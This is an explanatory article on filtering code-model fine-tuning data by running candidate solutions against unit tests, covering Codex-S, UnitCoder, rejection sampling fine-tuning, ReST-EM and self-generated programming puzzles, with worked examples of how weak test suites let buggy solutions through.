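# Filtering coding demonstrations by running them against unit tests

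## Coding demonstrations, unit tests and the idea of filtering

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers usually pretrain one on a very large body of text and source code, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing a programming task with a solution. Because some of the solutions are wrong, developers often run each one against a few unit tests, which are small test programs, and discard those that fail before training. This procedure, called execution filtering, requires runnable code and tests but no human reader. Its value depends heavily on how good the tests are.

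### What a pretrained code model imitates

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token (a word fragment or symbol) in a text. For code, much of that text comes from public repositories. To train Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories. They removed files that looked auto-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB. They did not filter by whether the code worked. They argued that a model with this training objective produces code as similar as possible to its training distribution, so it should continue confused code with more confused code even where it could do better. Codex did this in an experiment with buggy prompts.

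Other researchers have tested for the same tendency using bugs that programmers made and later fixed. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, found that Codex and similar models reproduced known single-statement bugs word for word up to twice as often as the known correct code. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 defects from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code before each faulty line. They then compared the line each model wrote next with both the buggy and the fixed version. The average model produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the buggy ones were identical to the historical bug. They had to score completions by textual similarity because a single line does not run on its own.

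Verbatim memory of particular bugs only partly explains why models reproduce them. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked 16,899 pairs of Java bugs and fixes against The Stack v2, a public code collection on which several open models trained. The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group of pairs, including the 67% of pairs where neither version appeared in the collection. The tendency was strongest where only the bug had appeared, and seeing only the fix helped little. Some of the models' token probabilities did favour the fix. Comparing the least probable token of each version favoured the fix in 68 to 79% of pairs, although other likelihood measures, such as the mean token probability, shifted towards the bug when the models had seen only the bug.

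These rates support the claim that a model trained on unfiltered human code will also reproduce the kinds of mistakes people make. They do not apply to ordinary code, because every item comes from a place where a programmer had already made a mistake, and the models were small or are old by 2026 standards.

### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

A developer who asks for a function wants one that works, not a typical function from GitHub. One way to make a pretrained model meet this need is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to raise the probability of solutions that the developer has chosen. Each training item is a *demonstration*, a programming task paired with a solution that the model learns to imitate. In the coding experiments of *TailSFT* (2026), for instance, each solution starts with a fixed line announcing the completed function, followed by the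 function itself.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex into a second model, Codex-S, to address a mismatch of this kind. Codex had learned from Python on GitHub, including configuration files, scripts and stored data, which have little to do with writing a function from a description. On this view, SFT mostly redirects what a model has already learned. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen family of open models, likewise says that earlier training supplies much of the knowledge and SFT reshapes it for following instructions.

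The training objective is short enough to write out. For a task $x$ and a solution made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the solution tokens before position $t$. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the demonstrated solution. Nothing in the formula refers to what the solution does when it runs. A wrong demonstration enters the sum on exactly the same terms as a right one, so whatever checking of correctness takes place has to happen before training, when the developer selects the data.

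### A median function and its tests

A coding task might be to return the median of a list of numbers. The exercise site Invent with Python gives the usual rule, which is to sort the list and take the middle number if the length is odd, or the average of the two middle numbers if it is even. A task's *specification* is the correct output for every allowed input, whether or not anybody checks that input. For the median task, it covers an unlimited number of lists.

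A *unit test* is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. All the tests that a developer uses to judge solutions to one task make up its *test suite*. Below is a candidate solution with a suite of two tests, in which `assert` stops the program if the statement after it is false:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
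assert median([5]) == 5
```

The candidate sorts the list, halves its length, rounds down, and returns the number at that position. Python counts positions from 0, so for a list of three numbers the candidate returns the one at position 1, which is the middle.

| Input | Correct median | Candidate returns | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | yes |
| [5] | 5 | 5 | yes |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 | no |

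The function passes both tests but is wrong. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, the upper of the two middle numbers, whereas the documentation for simplestatistics, a Python library, gives 2.5. The mistake is a natural one, and Lemmy (2018), in *Why is this code wrong?*, posted a programming quiz about the same fault to a Python forum. A careless extra test could easily miss it too, because among non-empty lists the function fails only when the length is even and the two middle numbers differ. It would therefore also pass a third test on [4, 4].

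A wrong solution that passes the tests is a *false positive*, and a correct solution that fails them is a *false negative*. The median task can produce false negatives too, because it leaves open what the function should do with an empty list. Invent with Python asks for `None`, while the median function in Python's standard library raises an error. If the author of a test suite tests for `None`, a solution that raises an error fails, although nothing in the task forbids it. For bug-finding tools the terms are reversed, and a false positive is a false alarm about good code.

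Developers also use test suites to measure models, and the standard measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled solutions passes a task's tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger number *n* of samples per task (200 in their case), counting the number *c* that pass, and averaging over tasks the quantity

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all failures. With 10 samples of which 3 pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The simpler estimate from the pass rate, 1 − 0.7², gives 0.51, which is a little too low. Since *c* counts samples that pass, a false positive raises pass@k just as a correct solution does, so a weak test suite can make a model look better than it is.

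### The filter in four steps

Execution filtering applies the same kind of test to the training data:

1. Collect programming tasks, with a test suite for each.
2. Collect candidate solutions. People may have written them, or the developer may sample them from a model: either the one in training or a *teacher model*, whose solutions serve to train another.
3. Run each candidate on the tests, in an isolated environment and under a time limit, since nobody has yet checked what the code does.
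4. Fine-tune the model on the candidates that pass.

Step 4 needs a *pass threshold*, the share of a suite's tests that a solution must pass to stay in the data. It is usually 100%. The candidate median function passes both of its tests, so it stays in the data as a demonstration and trains the model to return 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4].

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe using this procedure for NVIDIA's open model of the same name. They assembled about 165,000 competitive programming tasks and had a teacher model write out its reasoning and a program for each. They kept only the reasoning that led to correct code when a task had usable tests, and otherwise generally kept the longer answers, assuming that length reflects more thorough analysis. Length is a much weaker basis for selection than test results, but developers have little else to go on without tests. The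 Qwen Team fill some of this gap with an agent that plays the user. It tries to run the code or commands in a response and uses compiler output, runtime errors and changes in the environment to judge whether they helped.

Some checks take less compute than running unit tests but catch fewer errors. One cleaning step in *TailSFT* discards solutions that fail to parse, meaning they are not valid Python. The faulty median function does parse, so this step would not remove it.

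### Why running the code replaced comparing text

A developer who has a correct *reference solution* for a task might try to judge each candidate by how closely it resembles that solution, instead of running it. According to Chen and colleagues, this was the main way to evaluate code models before 2021. A common measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation. As *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) explains, BLEU counts the n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive tokens, that a text shares with one or more reference texts, usually for runs of up to four tokens.

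Textual similarity to a reference solution is a poor measure of correctness, because many different programs do the same thing and small changes of wording can change what a program does. A full reference solution for the median would sort the list, halve its length, and then treat odd and even lengths separately. The faulty candidate's code for the first two steps is almost identical. The one-line answer `statistics.median(xs)`, which calls Python's standard library, is correct but has almost no text in common with the reference. A BLEU score would very likely rank the faulty candidate above it.

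Chen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used solutions that their largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, had written for HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They computed each solution's BLEU score against the reference and, for each problem, plotted the scores of correct and incorrect solutions separately. The two distributions overlapped so heavily that no cut-off score would have separated working code from broken code, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. Because unit tests determined which solutions counted as correct, some of the "correct" group may have been false positives. BLEU was still a poor measure of correctness, since solutions that fail a sound test certainly behave differently from the reference, and many of those had high scores.

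In *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024), textual scores tracked pass@1 closely on average. CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares syntax and data flow, did best, with a correlation of 0.92. Yet the scores of individual correct and incorrect solutions still overlapped considerably. A score that is noisy on each solution may still rank whole models in roughly the right order, but the averages don't help a filter, which has to judge one solution at a time.

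Filtering by execution takes time and depends on somebody having written enough tests. *CodeScore* (2023) presents a model that estimates from a program's text whether it would pass its tests. Running the tests took about a thousand times longer than using the model. In the same experiments, a small number of tests was not enough to judge code.

How much damage a given suite does depends on the candidates as well. Let *r* be the share of candidates that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong one passes and *b* the chance that a correct one fails. The share of wrong solutions among the survivors is then

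$$\frac{(1-r)\,a}{(1-r)\,a + r\,(1-b)}.$$

Take a suite that passes 10% of wrong solutions and fails 5% of correct ones. If 80% of the candidates are correct, fewer than 3% of the surviving demonstrations are wrong. If only 20% are correct, as may happen when a model attempts tasks that are hard for it, the same suite yields a training set in which about 30% of the demonstrations are wrong. (The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

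Evaluating a unit-test filter requires checking both which wrong solutions it accepts and which correct ones it rejects. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a check of machine-generated tests on solutions verified as correct and solutions known to be wrong. Some of the tests made correct solutions time out or crash. Removing those tests restored correct solutions but sometimes also let wrong ones pass again.

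## Filtering human-written code: Codex-S

Chen and colleagues built the demonstrations for Codex-S from existing human-written code. Each one looked like a HumanEval problem. The prompt was a function signature and a docstring (the text at the top of a Python function that explains what it does), and the solution was the original function body. They needed tests for every function and got them in two different ways.

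### Contest and interview problems

Websites for programming contests and interview practice judge each submission by running it on tests that users cannot see. Chen and colleagues collected problem statements, function signatures and solutions from several popular sites and assembled 10,000 tasks. They considered such problems self-contained, well written and, on the sites themselves, generally very well tested. Because the sites often hide their complete test suites, they had to build their own. They turned the worked examples in the statements into tests, and extracted more by submitting incorrect solutions. (A site that reports the failing input and the expected answer with each rejection gives away one hidden test at a time.)

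A test extracted in this way has caught at least one wrong program, whereas an example in a problem statement mainly illustrates the task. Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how well such examples filter out wrong programs. It drew 1,000 samples per problem from Codex on APPS, a benchmark of coding problems with three examples in each statement. On the introductory problems, at least one sample passed the full test suite for 25.0% of problems, and a sample picked at random from those that passed the three examples did so for 22.8%. So on the problems that Codex solved at least once, about nine in ten of the samples that passed the examples also passed the full suite, on average. On interview-level problems the figures were 3.7% and 2.6%, or about seven in ten. These ratios exclude the problems that Codex never solved, where any sample that passed the examples was a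 false positive.

### Functions traced from running projects

The second source was open-source software. Many projects use continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds the project and runs its tests whenever the code changes. The configuration files list the commands that install and test the project, so an outsider can run it without working out how. Chen and colleagues followed these commands for GitHub projects that used travis or tox, two popular tools for this, and also included packages from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They ran all the code in a sandbox.

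While a project's integration tests ran, a Python facility called `sys.setprofile` let them record the inputs and output of every function call. Suppose that one of these tests produces a report, and that the report code calls `median([3, 1, 2])` and gets back 2. The tracer stores the list and the 2, and the pair becomes a unit test:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

Nobody has to write this test or know what a median is. The method produced only about 40,000 problems from millions of potential functions. Some functions take no input or return nothing, and most objects the tracer captured could not be saved and restored outside the sandbox unless the project was also installed there.

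Tracing also recorded calls to built-in and library functions, so the resulting problems tended to be the building blocks of command-line utilities. To solve them, a model needed little knowledge of algorithms, but it had to follow a plain description of what to implement. Chen and colleagues saw these problems as a useful complement to the puzzles from contest sites.

### Dropping the problems that no sample solved

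Some of these roughly 50,000 problems were unusable. A prompt might leave out a detail that the tests checked, producing false negatives. Other problems were stateful, so running the code once could change the result of the next run.

Chen and colleagues had Codex-12B, their largest model, write 100 solutions to each problem, or about five million programs. If none of the 100 passed the tests, they dropped the problem as ambiguous or too difficult. They repeated this verification several times to remove problems that were stateful or non-deterministic, such as writing a function that returns a random number.

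One pass in 100 is a lenient requirement. If each sample passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, a single round drops the problem with probability

$$(1-p)^{100}.$$

A problem that the model solves once in 20 attempts has a 0.6% chance of removal, while one that it solves once in 200 has a 61% chance. HumanEval contains a problem this hard for Codex-12B, which is to write the decoder for a simple character-shuffling cipher. The rule does not distinguish ambiguous problems from hard ones, so it probably removed some sound tasks as well.

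Codex-S trained on the human reference solution to each remaining problem, not on any of Codex-12B's samples. The samples were used only to select problems, whereas execution filtering usually selects demonstrations. If a sample passes, the prompt must contain enough information for a program to match the tests. The pass is much weaker evidence about the reference solution, which is a different program, and the paper does not describe a separate step that ran the reference solutions on the tests. The contest solutions may already have passed the hidden test suites of the sites they came from, which would be better evidence than passing a few reconstructed tests, but Chen and colleagues do not say whether they had.

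Later evidence suggests that incomplete prompts were a reasonable concern. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RepoST*, built a dataset of 7,415 functions from GitHub and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite functions in a companion evaluation set, using code from the surrounding project as context. On functions that had docstrings, GPT-4o passed the tests 39.6% of the time without the docstring and 42.4% with it. The rate rose to 61.0% with a longer docstring that GPT-4o had written after seeing the function, though some of that rise may come from descriptions that gave away the implementation. Still, the original docstrings added less than three points, so they evidently left out much of what the tests required.

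The problem filter did not remove all the poor descriptions from the Codex-S data either. Chen and colleagues used the same problems to train Codex-D, which writes a docstring for a given function. Codex-D sometimes produced docstrings such as "I just found this function online", and they suspected that developers put less time into docstrings than into code. A problem with a useless docstring can still pass the filter if the function's name is informative enough.

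### What a recorded test can show

The two kinds of test support different conclusions about the reference solution. In a contest example, the problem setter supplies the expected answer, so a solution can disagree with it. If the solution agrees and the example is correct, the solution is right on that input.

The expected answer for a traced function is whatever the function returned, so even a buggy function passes its own test as long as it behaves the same way twice. In software testing, an expected answer taken from the current version of the code is called a *regression oracle*. Developers use tests with these oracles to catch later changes in behaviour, but *TOGA* (2021) points out that such tests assume the current code is correct. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes an addition function with a bug that affects inputs whose first number is 10. A tool that records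 the function's behaviour on 10 and 8 writes a test requiring the answer 2, and a repaired function would fail that test.

To see how this interacts with the problem filter, suppose the faulty median function from the previous section is in an open-source project, under a docstring that correctly describes the median. For lists of even length, the function returns the upper of the two middle numbers.

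| Calls recorded during tracing | Correct sample | Sample with the same bug | Does the problem stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] gives 2 | passes | passes | yes, if any sample is correct or has the same bug |
| [3, 1, 2] gives 2; [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 3 | fails | passes | yes, if any of the 100 samples has the same bug |

In both rows, Codex-S would learn from the faulty function if the filter keeps the problem. In the first, the filter can even keep the problem because a correct sample passes. In the second, the filter might remove the problem, because solutions that follow the docstring fail. But the bug is common, and a model trained on a lot of GitHub code may well reproduce it at least once in 100 attempts. The filter therefore gives some protection against unusual faults that the recorded calls happen to trigger, but very little against ordinary mistakes.

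Chen and colleagues do not report checking the 40,000 traced functions for faults, so it is hard to say how many had them. The projects' developers maintained test suites, which is some evidence of quality, but an integration test exercises many functions together and may not reveal an error in one of them.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured what happens when tests come from faulty code. The study took 145 changes from the histories of three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and inserted faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. A language model then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8% revealed it, and existing tools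 would have thrown away even those, because they discard any test that fails on the current code. A language model can at least guess what the code was meant to do and so write a test that the code fails, but a tracer cannot, because every answer it records comes from the function under test.

### Training and results

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex models of several sizes on the remaining problems. They computed the loss only on the reference solution, not the prompt. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, to a tenth of the value they had used to train Codex. They stopped when the loss on held-out data levelled off, after fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion in the earlier training.

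Averaged over the model sizes, Codex-S beat the corresponding Codex model on HumanEval by 6.5 percentage points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100. At 12 billion parameters, pass@1 rose more than average, from 28.8% to 37.7%, but pass@100 rose only from 72.3% to 77.5%, so the smaller models must account for most of the average gain on pass@100.

The fine-tuned models also appeared to produce a narrower range of outputs. Temperature is a setting that controls the randomness of sampling. At temperature 0 a model always takes its most probable next token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. For every *k* above 1, Codex-S did best at a slightly higher temperature than Codex. Chen and colleagues suggested that Codex-S may have learned a narrower distribution, which would need more randomness to yield equally varied samples. The narrowing evidently did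 not stop the models from finding solutions within 100 attempts, since pass@100 went up. Some of the narrowing may reflect the loss of GitHub material unrelated to writing functions.

Codex-S also gained more than Codex from picking the sample with the highest mean log-probability per token, which requires no tests. For the largest Codex-S, this method beat a random pick by 11.6 points on average, over 2 points more than for Codex.

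### Correctness or format

The Codex-S experiment doesn't prove that training on tested code makes a model write better code, because the correctness of the solutions was only one of several differences between Codex-S and Codex. Codex-S had also seen up to 10 billion more tokens, in the same layout as HumanEval and from problems that Codex-12B could sometimes solve, with the loss restricted to function bodies.

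Section 4 of the paper doesn't report two runs that would have helped to separate these effects. In one, the model would be trained on the same 50,000 problems without the filter, to measure what dropping the unsolved problems added. The other would keep the prompts and the format but replace some reference solutions with wrong ones, to measure how much correctness matters.

Chen and colleagues aimed to fix the mismatch between GitHub code and the evaluation tasks, and they credit the gain to training data closer to the evaluation set. That would easily explain the size of the gain, since a model that has mostly seen whole files must first learn that the user wants one complete function. Training on correct solutions may also have helped, but the paper's results don't show whether correctness contributed a lot or very little.

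### Later datasets built from mined code

A later pipeline, *UnitCoder* (Ma, Shao and colleagues, 2025), partly separated the two effects. It started with functions from The Stack, a public collection of source code, and kept those that used common Python packages. Its unit tests came from an open model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, fine-tuned to write them, rather than from tracing running projects. The pipeline ran each function on the tests generated for it. If a function failed, a second model received the error messages and revised the code, for several rounds if necessary. Once the function passed, a third model added a docstring and comments and tidied the style. The pipeline produced more than 500,000 programs.

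UnitCoder treats the generated test as the standard and changes the human function if the two disagree, whereas Codex-S treated the traced function as the standard and required samples to match it. UnitCoder can therefore find bugs in human code, but the test may be wrong instead. Ma and colleagues checked their test writer on the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, and reported accuracies of 80.4% and 84.2%. If accuracy here means the share of generated tests that the reference solution passes, about 20% of the HumanEval tests and 16% of the MBPP tests rejected correct code, even though the functions were simple.

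In an example from their appendix, a generated test required an error when a data file listed something other than images, but the original function raised none. The revising model added a line that raises an error for missing files. This line comes immediately after a log message about *skipping* them, which suggests that the function's author meant it to continue. The revised code as printed would still fail the test, because a general error handler around the new line catches the error and only logs it.

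They ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time, by fine-tuning the open 7-billion-parameter model InternLM2.5-7B on different versions of the data. BigCodeBench is a benchmark of tasks that need many library calls, and BigCodeBench-Hard is its harder subset. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Fine-tuning data | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
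|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code data | 58.5 | 61.1 | 29.4 | 7.4 |
| General data and unchecked mined functions | 61.0 | 62.3 | 31.1 | 6.1 |
| General data and functions that passed, some after revision | 61.6 | 61.1 | 35.2 | 13.5 |
| General data and passing functions with new docstrings, comments and style | 67.1 | 66.2 | 39.3 | 17.6 |

Testing and revision together added 4.1 points on BigCodeBench and 7.4 on its hard subset, but almost nothing on HumanEval, and they lowered the MBPP score by about a point. The rewriting step, which was meant to preserve the functions' behaviour, added 4 to 6 points on each of the four. On short, self-contained functions like those in HumanEval, presentation seems to have mattered much more than passing tests.

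The comparison has its own weaknesses. The "testing" row combines filtering with repair, and the rewriting step could change more than format because its instructions allowed extra error handling. Ma and colleagues also trained their test writer on BigCodeBench's functions and tests, masking the functions to prevent leakage. The tests it wrote may still have favoured code in the benchmark's style, and BigCodeBench is where testing appeared to help most. The untuned model scored 65.2% on HumanEval, so the complete pipeline added only 1.9 points.

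Other projects have stayed closer to the original method. In *Synthesizing Software Engineering Data in a Test-Driven Manner*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) record how a project's functions interact at run time, then use that record to divide the project into small development steps, each with its own unit tests. In *RepoST*, a language model chooses the test inputs, and new code passes if it behaves like the original function on them, so the human code is again correct by definition. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the human functions alone raised its HumanEval score from 79.3% to 80.5%. Adding the model's own solutions that passed the tests raised the score to 84.8%, although this also made the training set larger.

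## Filtering a model's own solutions: rejection sampling and self-training

Human code usually provides one solution per task, so filtering out that solution also removes the task. A model can attempt the same task a hundred times, and even if only three attempts pass the tests, those three can serve as demonstrations. Developers call training on the passing attempts *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. When they repeat it, using each new model to generate the next round's candidates, it becomes a *self-training loop*. The model-written solutions in the RepoST experiment were of this kind.

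### The algorithm

The loop fits in a few lines:

```
model = base_model
repeat for each round:
    data = []
    for each task:
        candidates = N solutions sampled from model
        survivors  = candidates that pass every test in the task's suite
        survivors  = survivors without duplicates
        add at most C of the survivors to data
    model = base_model fine-tuned on data
```

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled 64 solutions per programming problem (N) and kept at most 10 that passed (C). In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) sampled 128 and kept at most 8, choosing the shortest when more than 8 passed.

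A model often writes the same short program many times. If every copy were kept, a program that appeared thirty times would get thirty times the weight of one that appeared once. Comparing the text removes only exact copies, so two programs that differ only in a variable name would both stay.

### What the survivors teach

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes solution $y$ for task $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the solution passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Keeping only the passing samples changes the distribution from $p$ to

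$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \sum_{y} r(x,y)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The denominator $s(x)$ is the solve rate, the chance that a single sample passes. Filtering reduces the probability of every failing solution to zero and multiplies the probability of every passing solution by the same factor, $1/s(x)$. Suppose a model writes four versions of the median function, with the invented probabilities below, and the suite still contains only the tests on [3, 1, 2] and [5].

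| Version | Probability before | Passes? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats odd and even lengths separately | 0.30 | yes | 0.375 |
| Calls `statistics.median` | 0.10 | yes | 0.125 |
| Returns the upper middle number | 0.40 | yes | 0.50 |
| Forgets to sort the list | 0.20 | no | 0 |

The solve rate is 0.8, so each surviving version gains by a factor of 1.25, including the faulty one in the third row.

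Fine-tuning on the solutions that pass reduces the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over solutions drawn from $q$, the model's own distribution restricted to passing solutions. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the minimum when $p_\theta$ equals $q$. The filter doesn't change the relative proportions of passing solutions, so a clever answer that the model almost never writes will remain rare if a common one also passes.

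If the model fit $q$ perfectly, a second round would change nothing, because every sample from $q$ already passes. In practice, a limited number of samples leaves some tasks with no passing solution, and a model that improves on other tasks may solve these in the next round.

Singh and colleagues derive the loop from *expectation-maximization* (EM), a general method for fitting models with an unobserved variable, which here is the solution. The aim is to raise the logarithm of the solve rate. For any distribution $q$ over passing solutions, Jensen's inequality gives

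$$\log s_\theta(x) = \log \sum_y r(x,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{r(x,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The E-step keeps the model fixed and chooses the $q$ that maximizes the right-hand side. This $q$ is the filtered distribution above, and it makes the two sides equal. The M-step keeps $q$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$. Since $\theta$ appears only in $p_\theta$, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the solutions that passed the tests. If both steps were exact, the average log solve rate on the training tasks would never fall from one round to the next. This guarantee does not extend to new tasks or to inputs that the tests leave out.

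Online reinforcement learning (RL) pursues a similar goal, the average reward, which here is the solve rate itself. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

This resembles fine-tuning on passing samples, except that the samples must come from the current model at each update. A self-training loop keeps the sampler fixed for a whole round, so a developer can generate and test all the solutions before training on them as usual. Singh and colleagues chose this arrangement because constantly resampling from large models takes a lot of compute. However, the samples go out of date as training proceeds. Failed samples also have no effect on the loss, whereas many RL algorithms compare each reward with an average and make the below-average solutions less likely.

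### Easy tasks and the cap

With solve rate $s$ and $N$ independent samples, the chance that at least one solution survives is

$$1-(1-s)^N.$$

The expected number of survivors is $sN$. The table applies both formulas to 64 samples per task, before and after a cap of 10, and ignores duplicates.

| Solve rate | Chance of at least one survivor | Expected survivors | Expected survivors after the cap |
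|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | nearly 100% | 57.6 | 10 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Without a cap on demonstrations per task, a task with a 90% solve rate contributes 90 times as many demonstrations as a task with a 1% solve rate, although the model has much less to learn from it. The cap reduces this ratio to about 16. It doesn't add solutions to hard tasks, and sampling more adds them slowly. At a solve rate of 0.1%, it takes about 700 samples to have a 50% chance that at least one passes the tests.

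The same imbalance appears in the loss function. The EM derivation gives each task equal weight, because $q$ sums to 1 for every task. Singh and colleagues minimise a loss that leaves out the division by the solve rate $s(x)$, so each task counts in proportion to its solve rate. Capping the number of surviving solutions per task makes the weights more equal.

### STaR, rejection sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM

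The early versions of the method came mostly from work on reasoning problems, where outputs are checked against a known final answer instead of unit tests. In *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems. When it gets a problem wrong, it receives the correct answer and tries to produce reasoning that leads there. The next model trains on the successful reasoning from both the first attempts and the retries, and the process repeats. The starting model must perform better than chance, and the small language model GPT-2 was too weak even on arithmetic. The method also works badly on yes-or-no questions and other problems where guessing often succeeds, because poor reasoning can then reach the right answer.

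Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used the name rejection sampling fine-tuning for a single round on school mathematics problems. Singh and colleagues then combined repeated rounds with many samples per task, and called their version ReST-EM. They compare the methods as follows:

| Method | Samples per task | Rounds | Each round starts from | Tasks without a success |
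|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | one, at temperature 0 | several | the base model | retried with the answer shown |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | many, at a higher temperature | one | – | left out |
| ReST-EM | 32 for mathematics, 64 for code | several | the base model | left out |

In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues showed the model the answer to get data on hard tasks. They found that this substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, so they dropped it and relied on sampling alone.

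For code, they used the 2,342 introductory training problems in APPS and two versions of Google's PaLM 2, a smaller one tuned for code (PaLM 2-S*) and the large PaLM 2-L. They kept at most 10 solutions per problem that passed its test cases, so a round could yield at most 23,420 demonstrations. They evaluated each round on the APPS test problems, and on HumanEval to see whether the gains carried over.

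Most of the improvement on APPS came in the first round. PaLM 2-S* gained 5.6 points and PaLM 2-L gained 6.4. Further rounds lowered the scores on APPS and HumanEval, even though performance on the training problems kept rising about linearly. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of problems. Later rounds still helped a little in mathematics, where their training set was about three times as large.

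The mathematics experiments also tested whether extra rounds help beyond supplying more data. PaLM 2-L solved 41.0% of the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples per problem. This fits the idea that a better sampler finds solutions to problems that the first model could not solve. But the differences are small, and Singh and colleagues did not measure the noise because they considered repeated training runs too expensive.

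Fine-tuning the previous round's model instead of restarting from the base model gave similar results on APPS but substantially worse results on HumanEval. A model that continues from round to round can drift further from its original abilities, while restarting limits the drift to one round of fine-tuning.

PaLM 2-L also did better after training on its own solutions than after training on human ones. Part of the advantage came from quantity, since the human data usually had one solution per problem. To control for this, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 mathematics questions and trained on one solution to each, written by a person or by the model. The model's solutions still gave the better result. They suggest this may be because these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. If so, some of the benefit of self-training comes from familiar style, as with the rewritten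 functions in the UnitCoder experiment. An experiment therefore has to hold style constant to isolate the effect of the filter.

### Puzzles that include their own checker

Haluptzok and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to doing this. Their tasks were *programming puzzles*, in which a Python function checks a proposed answer. A solution is a second function that returns an answer the checker accepts:

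```python
def f(n: int):              # the puzzle
    return n > 1000 and n % 7 == 3

def g():                    # a solution
    return 7 * 143 + 3

assert f(g())
```

The checker is the entire specification here, so any value that makes `f` return `True` is correct by definition and the filter has no false positives. A test suite for the median task, by contrast, can only sample the specification. The tradeoff is that the puzzle is a narrower task, since `g` has to succeed only on the inputs that the puzzle supplies.

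The models wrote the puzzles as well as the solutions. Haluptzok and colleagues started from P3, a public collection with 155 training and 228 test puzzles. They showed a model a random selection of training puzzles, without solutions, and had it continue the list. They then removed duplicates, code that did not parse and puzzles with trivial answers. For example, if a puzzle's answer was a whole number, they tried every value from −10 to 100 and dropped the puzzle if any of them worked. About half the generated puzzles failed these checks.

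For each remaining puzzle, the model attempted 128 solutions, with five worked examples in the prompt and a one-second limit on running time. The surviving puzzle-solution pairs became training data for three open GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Codex also generated a dataset, but Haluptzok and colleagues could not fine-tune Codex itself because the only interface they had to it did not allow fine-tuning.

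To measure the filter's effect, they built a second Codex dataset without checking the solutions. The table gives pass@100 on the test puzzles for the 2.7-billion-parameter model after one pass through each dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Puzzle–solution pairs | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5% |
| Human puzzles with checked Codex solutions | 635 | 10.5% |
| Checked data from the 125M model | 1 million | 15.4% |
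| Checked data from the 1.3B model | 1 million | 18.9% |
| Checked data from the 2.7B model itself | 1 million | 20.6% |
| Unchecked data from Codex | 1 million | 21.5% |
| Checked data from Codex | 1 million | 38.2% |

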